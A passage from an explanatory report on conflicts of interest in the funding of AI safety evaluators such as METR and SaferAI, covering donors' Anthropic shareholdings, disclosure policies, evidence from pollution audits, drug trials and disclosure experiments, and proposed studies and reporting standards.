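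Privacy is a reasonable argument for not disclosing personal ties. A junior grant officer shouldn't have to publicly announce a new relationship because her partner works for a grantee. The argument is much weaker for financial holdings, because a foundation can publish its shares in Anthropic without revealing anyone's relationships.

Open Philanthropy explained in a public summary of its conflict policy that each grant investigator kept a list of relationships and financial interests that might conflict with their work, and updated it at least once a year. Its lawyers picked out the conflicts that needed action. They could take the investigator off the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or require the investigator to tell the people approving the grant about the conflict. Staff also could not trade in companies on a restricted list.

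Suppose an investigator's husband works at Anthropic and she is handling a grant to an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models. Under this procedure, she should list his job, and the lawyers could give the grant to a colleague. This protects the decision better than a published note would, because someone with authority can act before the money goes out. But readers of the evaluator's report won't know about the conflict or any reassignment.

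The summary covers the private interests of Open Philanthropy's team members but doesn't mention what its main donors own. Staff had to disclose internally any gift worth more than $50 from a grantee. The summary had no corresponding rule for a donor with hundreds of millions of dollars in an AI company. Open Philanthropy may well have handled such a holding in some other way, but an outsider couldn't tell whether it had.

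Open Philanthropy reserved the right to publish a relationship when it thought this would help others learn from its work and give more effectively. Its grant pages had a similar purpose. *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant* described them as a way to share Open Philanthropy's findings so that others could build on them, and said that the amount of detail varied. Another philanthropist may want to know why Open Philanthropy chose one evaluator over another, but someone deciding whether to believe that evaluator needs to know who would lose money if its findings were bad. A funder that writes only for other philanthropists could easily leave this out.

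These rules all date from before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has confirmed that he and Tuna have a stake in Anthropic. He said the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought no personal benefit, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes had reported that the couple moved the stake into an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025.

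Outsiders have only a rough idea of the stake's size. In November 2025, Forbes estimated that it was worth $500 million. Forbes later put the upper limit at 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion when it went public, according to *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026), and 0.8% of that is $12 billion. The true figure could be far lower, because 0.8% is a ceiling and new shares dilute existing ones. Moskovitz could settle the matter by publishing the percentage.

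Moskovitz's statement answers the suspicion that he funds AI safety work to enrich himself, but the foundation still has an interest in Anthropic's success. If its stake were worth $7 billion and fell by 10%, the foundation would have $700 million less to give away. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion in grants in 2026, so a loss of that size would worry many organisations hoping for those grants. No single evaluation is likely to move Anthropic's shares that much, but an evaluator that depends on the foundation would still have some reason to want the shares to rise.

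A stake in Anthropic also gives its holder a financial interest in findings about OpenAI and Google, since a damaging report on a competitor could send customers to Anthropic. An evaluator that discloses such a stake only when it reports on Anthropic would leave this interest undisclosed.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient Giving. That is a fair correction, because Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are legally separate. But grantees have little reason to care about the distinction, because their income depends on both organizations. Coefficient Giving recommends the grants, and Good Ventures is its main source of money.

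### Where holdings appear in public records

Good Ventures' most recent public tax return doesn't mention Anthropic by name. According to Protos, the foundation reported $10.1 billion in assets and named hundreds of listed stocks, but grouped its private equity and venture capital into general categories. The Anthropic shares might be in one of those categories, or another nonprofit might hold them, so readers couldn't have confirmed the stake from this return.

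Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, is also of limited help. Amazon and Alphabet are the only large outside shareholders named in it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic didn't individually name the tech companies, venture investors and asset managers that owned less than 5% and weren't selling shares. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 5% is $70 billion, far more than the reported stakes of two of its biggest financial backers, ICONIQ Capital (about $17 billion) and Menlo Ventures (about $14 billion). A philanthropist who wasn't selling shares could therefore own tens of billions of dollars of Anthropic stock without being named in the prospectus.

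Anthropic would have had to name smaller investors if they had sold shares in the offering, but none did. Its seven founders each sold about 3.4 million shares, which made up all 23.6 million shares offered by existing shareholders.

Anthropic's stock is now publicly listed, which should make some holdings easier to find. A foundation that itemises its listed stocks will have to include any Anthropic shares it owns directly, though the first returns to cover the end of 2026 could arrive as late as November 2027. Large investment managers report much sooner, because they have to disclose their US-listed shares every quarter. Neither filing would identify shares that a donor owns personally, and they might not identify shares held through a private fund.

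Donor-advised funds can own AI shares too. Dario Amodei can vote 4.6 million Anthropic shares that belong to such funds, worth over $320 million at the bottom of the offer range, Financial Express reports. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and Anthropic's lead independent director, set up a fund that expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of the shares on offer. If a fund like this gave money to an evaluator, the grant record would not show that the money depended on Anthropic's share price. There is no evidence that any of these funds has given money to METR.

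The table compares the documents that someone tracing a holding might consult.

| Document | Information about holdings in AI companies | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's OpenAI grant page, 2017 | None | Shared house, engagement, board seat, advisers |
| Summary of Open Philanthropy's conflict policy, 2025 | Staff disclose theirs internally; nothing on the main donors | Staff disclose theirs internally |
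| METR's list of supporters | None | None |
| Good Ventures' tax return | Listed stocks by name, private holdings only by category | Not its purpose |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Founders and other insiders, and outside investors with at least 5% | Some family interests of insiders |

Coefficient Giving could fill the gap by stating in one sentence on its website which AI companies its main donors own shares in and roughly how much they own. It could then link to that sentence from the page for every grant to an evaluator.

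### Tracing METR's supporters

Tracing funders' stakes in AI companies starts with the funders an evaluator names. For each one, the reader has to find out whose money it is, then look for a filing, a statement from that person, or a report in an established news outlet that links them to an AI company. A rumour on social media isn't enough, because a false claim about someone's investments is hard to undo.

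METR names its supporters on its About page without mentioning what any of them own. The results below therefore come from other sources.

| Supporter on METR's list | Whose money | Public evidence of a stake in a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, for the 2025 grant | Press reports of a stake in Anthropic |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Press report that Eric Schmidt has invested in Anthropic |
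| "Individuals from Jane Street" | Unnamed employees | None for the individuals; the firm has invested in Anthropic |
| The Audacious Project | A group of donors METR doesn't name | Impossible to check without names |
| Pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden | Donors METR doesn't name | Impossible to check without names |
| Other named foundations and individuals | Mostly clear from the name | Not established |

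Tallinn is the clearest case of a funder with a stake in an AI company. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021 and sits in on its board meetings as an observer, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Asianet Newsable named him among Anthropic's investors when the company went public. The current size of his stake isn't public.

Schmidt's connection is easier to find than Tallinn's because his name is on the organisation. Asianet Newsable lists him as an Anthropic investor, and he may still own Alphabet shares because he used to run Google. Schmidt Sciences is legally separate from his personal investments, but if his wealth funds its grants, the organisation has more to give when those investments do well.

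It is harder to tell whether METR's donors from Jane Street have a stake in Anthropic. Anthropic named the trading firm among the investors in its September 2025 funding round, but METR credits the donations to individuals from the firm, who may own no Anthropic shares themselves. Their pay probably depends on the firm's profits, but Anthropic may account for only a tiny part of those. METR could ask the donors what they own and publish a one-line answer without naming them.

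No stake in an AI company has been established for the remaining foundations, but they may still have one. If neither the foundation nor METR publishes anything about its investments, a reader can't tell a trivial holding through an index fund from a large direct stake.

Moskovitz and Tuna don't appear in the table because METR's list doesn't name them, Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR deliberately reduced its dependence on this source of money. But METR's list ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule out funding from them.

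### Why the size of a gift doesn't settle the matter

Tallinn's reported funding for METR in 2025 was $548,000, most of it a matching pledge. That is less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in 2026, so METR is unlikely to change its findings for fear of losing his money.

A donor can have more influence than the size of the gift suggests, though. A matching pledge pays out only when other people give, so most of the $548,000 may have helped bring in money from others. A respected fund's recommendation can also attract donors who don't have time to investigate an evaluator themselves. An evaluator may also hope for a much larger gift later, especially from a donor whose shares have just become easy to sell.

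A gift's influence also depends on when it arrives. A gift of $100,000 can save an evaluator with three employees and two months of savings, and its founders may feel grateful long after that sum has become trivial to its budget. The current year's accounts alone won't show this influence.

Tallinn's money matters far more at SaferAI, which rates twelve AI companies on their safety practices. He is its primary funder, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on projects including its rating method. Anthropic consistently comes first in the ratings. SaferAI has no published policy on disclosing conflicts of interest, according to the newsletter.

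SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score repeatedly, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. This is some evidence that SaferAI isn't trying to please Tallinn. But customers and politicians may pay more attention to the ranking than to the score, and Anthropic can stay first while its score falls. SaferAI publishes its method, so a better test would be for someone with no ties to Anthropic to apply the same 65 criteria and see whether Anthropic still ranks first.

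It therefore helps to judge a conflict by both how much the evaluator depends on the donor and how much the donor has at stake in the company. A donor who supplies half of an evaluator's budget could put heavy pressure on it, but has almost no financial reason to if they own only $5,000 of Alphabet through a pension fund. A donor who owns $2 billion of Anthropic has a strong reason, but little power if they supply 1% of the budget. The danger comes from a donor with both the power and the financial reason, and readers can identify one only if the evaluator publishes the size of the gift and the funder publishes the size of the holding.

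### The September 2026 dispute over METR

On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and named METR as an example, the New York Post ran a cover story about METR's links to Anthropic. *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026), a sympathetic article on the conservative site Townhall, repeats the main claims. Paul Christiano, who led METR's former parent, the Alignment Research Center, was a friend and former colleague of Amodei. He held an early position on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and METR's leaders have professional or family ties to him. Donors close to effective altruism have supported METR's wider circle and also invested in Anthropic. The Post quoted critics who argued that these ties could make METR less willing to challenge Anthropic.

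METR rejected this description. It said that it accepts no gifts from AI company staff, that its funders have no say over its projects, and that a 2022 grant to its former parent organization was kept separate from its own money.

The Post's claim about investors is the most serious one for a funding policy, and the public evidence partly supports it. Tallinn and Schmidt have both reportedly invested in Anthropic, and organisations they finance have supported METR. METR's answer about company staff doesn't apply to them, because neither man works for Anthropic. METR could also strengthen its reply by publishing how much, if anything, it received from company staff under the looser rule that Barnes described in 2025.

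If funders have no say over projects, which is METR's second point, Tallinn can't tell METR to test OpenAI instead of Anthropic. He can still stop giving, although that threat would matter more from a donor who supplied a fifth of the budget.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Open Philanthropy made the 2022 grant, which was worth about $1.5 million. METR says the money was kept separate. This is plausible, since the center also had its own research to pay for, but only the center's accounts could confirm it. Even if METR had spent all the money, the grant would be weak evidence of dependence, because it is four years old and small next to METR's present funding.

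The claims about Christiano concern personal ties rather than money. His former place on the trust links him to Anthropic, because the trust can elect a majority of the company's board, but it isn't evidence that he owned part of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The family ties to METR's leaders are a better reason for concern, and METR could address them by naming who stays out of its work on Anthropic.

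The Post's argument from shared beliefs is its weakest. People who think AI might cause a catastrophe have an obvious reason to report danger, so their beliefs could as easily make them too harsh on Anthropic as too lenient. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026 is better evidence about METR's conduct than a list of who has worked with whom, though it doesn't prove that METR is independent.

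Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made a stronger accusation in a post on X that attracted nearly 5 million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. He also claimed that the same money pays for alarming journalism about AI, and that this journalism raises the value of the shares. Protos reported the claims but didn't check whether they were true.

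Parts of Bass's account are accurate. Moskovitz confirmed the shares, and Coefficient Giving has supplied most of the funding of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which says that donors don't control its reporting. The link to METR is much less certain. The grant to METR's former parent dates from 2022, and METR's current list doesn't include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. The shares also may not have paid for anything yet, since a foundation with billions of dollars in other assets can make grants without selling a stake in a private company.

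Bass's theory is also hard to test because almost any finding would fit it. It holds that Anthropic's shares benefit both when METR reassures the public about the company and when journalists frighten the public about AI. A more useful accusation would name a finding that METR softened or delayed and a donor who gained from it. Neither Townhall's account of the Post story nor Protos' account of Bass's post includes such an accusation.

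METR could have answered much of this in advance by stating its income from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving since 2023, even if the figure was zero. Bass would then have had to prove or drop the central step in his argument. METR says in its conflict policy that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders", but its list of funders doesn't include amounts, so readers can't judge how far it has succeeded.

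### Whether funders should itemise their holdings

Funders have several reasons not to publish their holdings. A wealthy donor may fear begging letters or threats if strangers can estimate their wealth. A private company may require its investors to keep deal terms confidential. Much ownership is also indirect. A foundation may invest in a venture fund, which invests in another fund, which owns 0.3% of an AI company. Tracking every such stake would take time the foundation could spend choosing better grants, and the resulting list might be too long to be useful.

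The value of these stakes also changes quickly. A foundation that truthfully reported in January that 2% of its assets were in Anthropic could have 10% there by December without buying more shares. Critics could then accuse it of hiding something.

Most of these difficulties disappear if the funder doesn't have to list every investment. Open Philanthropy's rules on its staff's personal investments left out index funds and mutual funds, and a rule for funders could do the same. A funder could report only its direct stakes in a few frontier AI companies, once a year, with values given as broad ranges. If a contract prevents it from disclosing the value of a holding, it can often still confirm that the holding exists. A donor who wants privacy can report a stake as a percentage of the foundation's assets instead of a dollar figure.

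The size of these fortunes has strengthened the case for reporting. In January 2026, Anthropic's seven founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion from an earlier valuation. At the bottom of the offer range, 80% of the shares they held before the listing, including options, would be worth about $95 billion. The pledge names no recipients. METR would have to refuse gifts that the founders direct while they work at Anthropic, but an evaluator without such a rule could accept them. Some of the money may eventually reach evaluators through foundations with unfamiliar names, and if those foundations don't publish their holdings, readers will struggle to recognise it as Anthropic money.

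A conflict note for a grant to an evaluator might look like this:

> The recipient tests models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 31 December 2026, we held between $100 million and $500 million of Anthropic shares, about 12% of our assets. Our founder also personally owns Anthropic shares. We have no other direct holdings in companies the recipient tests. One of our directors is married to an Anthropic employee and took no part in deciding to make this grant. We will update this note every January until the grant ends.

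Funders can easily forget to disclose their other holdings. If they publish a note only when they have a conflict, a page without one could mean that the funder owns no relevant shares or that it never checked. A funder with no relevant shares can say so in a short public statement without giving up any privacy.

An evaluator can ask for this information before it accepts a large grant, even if its funders haven't adopted the practice themselves. It can put the answer next to the donor's name and repeat it in reports on the companies in which the donor has a stake and their direct competitors. If a donor refuses to answer and a small evaluator decides it can't afford to turn the money down, it can write "holdings not disclosed" beside the gift.

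## Evidence on whether refusing, disclosing or pooling money changes findings

Rules about evaluators' money assume that the payer can influence the findings. No published study appears to test this by comparing AI evaluators' funding with their results. The best evidence comes from pollution audits, drug trials and laboratory experiments on advice, each of which differs from AI evaluation in important ways.

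The closest work on AI consists of arguments and simulations. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies that rank language models may favour their own customers, and notes that Scale AI evaluated models from OpenAI and Cohere while selling services to both. That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that any ranking changed. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues simulated a market of AI companies, customers, funders, a regulator and an evaluator, with language models making some of the decisions. Their main experiment varied whether a benchmark's questions were public, rather than who paid for it. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses and don't claim that it predicts how real organisations behave.

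### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test an alternative. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years.

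| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements (back-checks) | Only for research, near the end | 20% of readings, throughout |
| Bonus for accuracy | No | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

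For the back-checks, staff from engineering colleges returned to a plant, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. This gave the researchers an independent measure of what each report should have contained, which nobody has for AI evaluators.

The old system worked very badly, even though its rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and threatened cheats with the loss of their licence. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good. The average fee was well below the cost of taking all the measurements, so many auditors had probably skipped some.

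Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some firms audited plants under both the old and new systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, and they reported more violations under the new one. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut. This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group strongly affected it. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings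 within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so an honest report posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit.

### Why nobody can credit the central pool alone

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool, the random assignment, the higher fee, the back-checks or the bonus. Every plant in the new system got all five, and the sample was too small to test each one separately.

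The parts also depend on each other. If a pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, a reputation for leniency would still have won them business. If plants had no longer chosen their auditors but nobody had checked the readings, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and made up the numbers, or taken a bribe.

The timing of the bonus suggests that rewarding accuracy helped even after the plants had stopped paying the auditors. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Reported pollution under the new system jumped as soon as the bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. However, all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

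Adding government inspections had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same team's report to one of the trial's funders, describes a second experiment in which retired officials roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. The team attributed this to inspections being several steps away from a penalty.

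Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor and the polluting plant pays a fixed fee. If this works as well as the trial did, it would mean that company money is tolerable as long as the company can't choose who receives it. The trial doesn't directly support that conclusion, because it paid auditors from a pool.

### How far AI evaluation resembles Gujarat

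A paid AI evaluator has much the same incentive as a Gujarati auditor. But a pollution auditor measures a known quantity against a legal limit, and two competent teams should get similar readings. AI evaluators rarely have an agreed limit, and two honest teams can get different results because one found a better way to prompt the model. This makes a deliberately skewed result harder to detect, and a back-check would sometimes cast doubt on an evaluator who had done nothing wrong.

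The law also required plants in Gujarat to submit an audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that an AI company controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays for the work. METR's rule therefore changes only one of the things that the Gujarat trial changed, the source of the money. The trial had no group in which plants chose their auditors but a neutral party paid them, so its results don't show how well METR's arrangement works.

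Credit ratings may be a closer parallel because they also depend heavily on judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The gap was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the hope of future fees softened the ratings.

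The Gujarat team also found a problem with relying on reputation, the main defence of evaluators that charge fees. Some auditors did good work even in the corrupt market. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013) suggests that these firms survived by using their reputations to protect selected clients from the regulator. Plants with high-quality auditors received fewer costly penalties. The evidence is tentative, but an AI evaluator could do something similar by being strict in most reports and lenient with its most important client.

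### What company sponsorship does in medicine

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship far more than anyone else. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. It included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

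Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At that second ratio, if 60% of independently funded studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80% of sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

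These ratios don't prove that sponsors bias research. A company may pay for a large trial only when earlier work suggests that the drug will succeed, and its trials would then have better results even if everyone involved was honest. Companies may also test their drugs against weaker alternatives. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, against 67% of the others. When the researchers compared only trials that used the same kind of alternative, the remaining gap was not statistically significant, although the smaller groups also made a real difference harder to detect.

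The Cochrane reviewers nevertheless concluded that standard checks on a study's methods miss an industry bias. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of those checks, and better on blinding (hiding who receives the treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Sponsors picking better drugs would not easily explain this mismatch, because a better drug should improve the results as well as the conclusion.

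Other studies have found a similar gap between results and conclusions. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* matched 25 industry-funded datasets with 25 others. All of the industry-funded analyses reached favourable conclusions, compared with 80% of the others, although the measured effects did not differ importantly. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal research on statins, a class of heart drugs, and found larger benefits in studies without industry money. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies favoured the drug in their conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others, a difference that could be due to chance.

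If AI evaluators behave like medical researchers, a funder's influence will probably be easier to find in a report's summary than in its scores. A reader with time for only one check could compare the summary with the scores.

Cochrane does not seem to have updated the review. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues published a journal version in 2018, but its searches also ended in 2015, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, still relies on the 75 papers. Newer studies have mixed results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results favourable to the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry money and the size of the effect in cardiovascular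 trials, but only 12% of its trials had no industry money, so it could easily have missed a link.

The medical ratios could overstate the effect of a fee on an outside AI evaluator, because drug companies carry out many of the sponsored studies themselves. Those studies are more like an AI company's internal tests than a report by Apollo. The ratios could also understate the effect, because drug trials follow published reporting standards and registered plans, while AI evaluators can usually decide what to emphasise after seeing the results.

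### How people respond to a disclosed conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with a jar of coins. An adviser estimated the jar's value for a listener, who then guessed it and earned more for accuracy. Advisers with a conflict of interest gained when the listener guessed too high. In some rounds the listener learned about this conflict.

Listeners did not discount the advice of these advisers as much as they should have, and advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed. Suppose a jar holds $15 and an adviser with an undisclosed conflict says $18. With disclosure, the adviser says $23, the listener takes off $3 for bias, and the listener ends up at $20, further from the truth than if they had simply believed the $18. (These amounts are invented to show the mechanism.)

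Cain and colleagues gave two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. They may also find it easier to mislead a listener who has been warned, because they feel the listener has been treated fairly. The same researchers examined both reasons further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Some later experiments found that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge these results in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, but doubt that they apply outside the laboratory, because disclosure worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the objection is a good one, because an AI evaluator who softens a summary probably believes the softer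 version, and the reader can't tell how much of the softening is due to the money.

Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition is a weaker safeguard when the client is the company being tested.

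Disclosure can also change what payers do. According to Deck and Tracy's summary of the research, US laws that require drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors have had mixed effects. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drugs. After a 2012 federal law, average payments barely changed, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. If evaluators had to publish every donation, occasional donors might likewise stop giving, which would leave evaluators more dependent on committed donors.

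Some of an AI evaluator's readers differ from the listeners in these experiments because they are specialists who can examine the data and will read many reports from the same evaluator. A minister or journalist who sees one sentence in a system card is much closer to the listener in the coin-jar experiment. The timing differs too. Advisers in the laboratory exaggerated immediately after the disclosure, while METR's staff are unlikely to think of the donor page each time they write up a result.

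### What refusing, disclosing and changing the payer can do

Refusing company money removes an evaluator's fear of losing the next fee. The Gujarat trial and the medical research both suggest that this fear can affect reports, although neither can show how large the effect is in AI. Refusal does not change companies' control over access or donors' shareholdings.

Disclosure is most useful to readers who can check the work. The coin-jar experiments suggest that people are bad at adjusting a conclusion in their heads, but a specialist who knows that OpenAI paid for a report can compare its summary with its tables or ask another team to repeat the main test. Moore drew a more radical lesson from his experiments, saying in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that "we really ought to look more at eliminating" conflicts than at just disclosing them.

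A useful disclosure also has to include more than a name. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting drug trials, asks researchers to describe what each funder did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of the trial. The SPIRIT guideline treats free drugs, equipment and services as a form of financial support, which by analogy would cover free tokens. An evaluator could follow both in a few lines:

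> Anthropic paid us $250,000 for this evaluation and gave us usage credits worth $40,000. It proposed two of the nine tests. It read a draft and asked for four changes, and we made three, all factual corrections. It had no vote on our conclusions.

Such disclosures also help researchers study the effects of funding, a benefit that funding policies rarely mention. Medical researchers could compare sponsored with independent trials only because most trial reports declare their funding. If AI evaluators did the same in every report, researchers could eventually find out whether funding changes evaluators' findings.

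Disclosure is most likely to backfire when an evaluator treats it as a substitute for other safeguards. A manager who thinks readers have been warned may be less careful about keeping a client away from the draft. An evaluator can guard against this by applying the same rules on drafts and publication whether or not it discloses a payment.

Changing who pays the evaluator has the strongest evidence, but only when combined with other changes, as in the Gujarat experiment. A pool that collects money from AI companies but lets each company choose its evaluator would lack the experiment's random assignment. In a closer copy, someone other than the company would choose the evaluator, fix a fee high enough to cover proper work, and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. An accuracy bonus would be the hardest part to copy because the second team's answer may be no more correct than the first's.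 Rewarding agreement between the teams could also lead evaluators to run only the obvious tests.

### A study that could test AI evaluators

A researcher could start by checking for a mismatch between results and conclusions, the pattern seen in medicine. Before a test, each evaluator would write down which scores it would consider worrying. Afterwards, readers who didn't know the company, the evaluator or the payer would judge whether the summary was milder than the results justified. The researcher wouldn't need to know how dangerous the model really is. This method wouldn't detect a payer's influence on which tests the evaluator ran, so a second team should also repeat a random fifth of the evaluations, with the same access and its own choice of methods.

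Comparing Apollo's reports with METR's can't settle whether money changes findings, because the two organizations differ in too many other ways. It would be better to compare reports by the same evaluator under different funding, as the Gujarat researchers did with firms that worked under both systems. For example, researchers could compare Epoch's reports on companies that were its clients at the time with its reports on companies that weren't. It would be better still if several companies agreed to let a lottery decide whether they or a foundation paid for each evaluation.

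The main obstacle is the small number of evaluators. Suppose 80% of company-paid evaluations reach a favourable conclusion and 60% of the others do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 82 evaluations in each group, or 164 in all. The ICML mapping study found about 166 evaluations that were not internal, but reports by one evaluator tend to resemble each other, so ten of them provide less information than ten reports by different evaluators. If each evaluator contributed ten reports and the correlation between them was a modest 0.2, the study would need about 460 reports from 46 evaluators, far more than the handful of specialists in the field.

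*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, a study of reviews on artificial sweeteners, shows how imprecise comparisons between small groups can be. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 others. The risk ratio was 17.25, with a confidence interval from 2.34 to 127.29. A similar result for AI evaluators would attract press coverage, but the size of the effect would still be almost unknown.

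An experiment on individual researchers could avoid this problem. Each of 164 people with relevant skills would be paid to write a one-page assessment of the same test data from a model. Half would know that the model's developer would read the assessments and choose whom to hire for a second paid job, while the other half would know that a lottery would decide. Readers who did not know which group a writer was in would then score how severe each assessment was. The stakes would be smaller than a real evaluator's, and a lone researcher has no colleagues to object to a soft summary. But the experiment would isolate the incentive that most worries critics of paid evaluation. At $1,000 per assessment, the fees would total $164,000, not counting the second jobs and the readers' time.

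Researchers could also practise on a related subject with more published research, such as AI programming tools. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of studies on these tools, flags those funded by companies with a commercial interest, including GitHub's experiments on its own assistant, Copilot. A researcher could test whether vendor-funded studies find larger gains than independent ones that used similar tasks. The result would be about product research rather than safety testing, but it would at least be evidence from the AI industry.

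Any study of published reports would miss evaluations that a company kept secret, and those may be the ones where its influence was greatest. Drug researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before the results are known. AI evaluators could likewise record each evaluation's date, subject and payer in a register when the work begins, withholding the company's name until release if necessary. Researchers could then check whether paid evaluations go unpublished more often than unpaid ones.

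## Standards, laws and proposals on how evaluators are paid

In 2026, California and Illinois passed laws on what payment AI auditors may accept, and members of Congress introduced a bill that would license auditors nationally. The auditors covered by the laws and the bill mostly check whether a company follows the law or its own safety plan. Evaluators such as METR also test the models themselves, but one organisation could do both jobs.

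None of the new rules bans company fees. They can be compared by whether each one defines financial independence, requires disclosure of fees, bars ownership or other business ties, and covers donors as well as clients.

### What evaluation reports disclosed about money

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard record of who carried out an evaluation and under what conditions. An evaluator could publish this information separately or in its report. The card would cover the scope and methods of the test, the auditors' expertise and background, their access to the model, how they were chosen and how they were paid. The payment entry would include funding sources and incentives, so it would cover donors as well as clients. The card doesn't define independence or bar any kind of money.

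The researchers also scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published between October 2023 and February 2025, on how much of this information they contained. Twelve described the auditors' expertise and three described their background. The worst result of the nine categories was for "integrity", which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid. Only three reports scored above zero on it, and all three got the lower of the two passing scores.

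Those three reports all came from developers (one from Cohere and two from Google). The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes scored zero. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a zero doesn't mean that the evaluator had a conflict of interest. Most readers can guess who funds a government institute, but someone who read only one of the METR or Apollo reports would have learned little or nothing about the evaluator's money.

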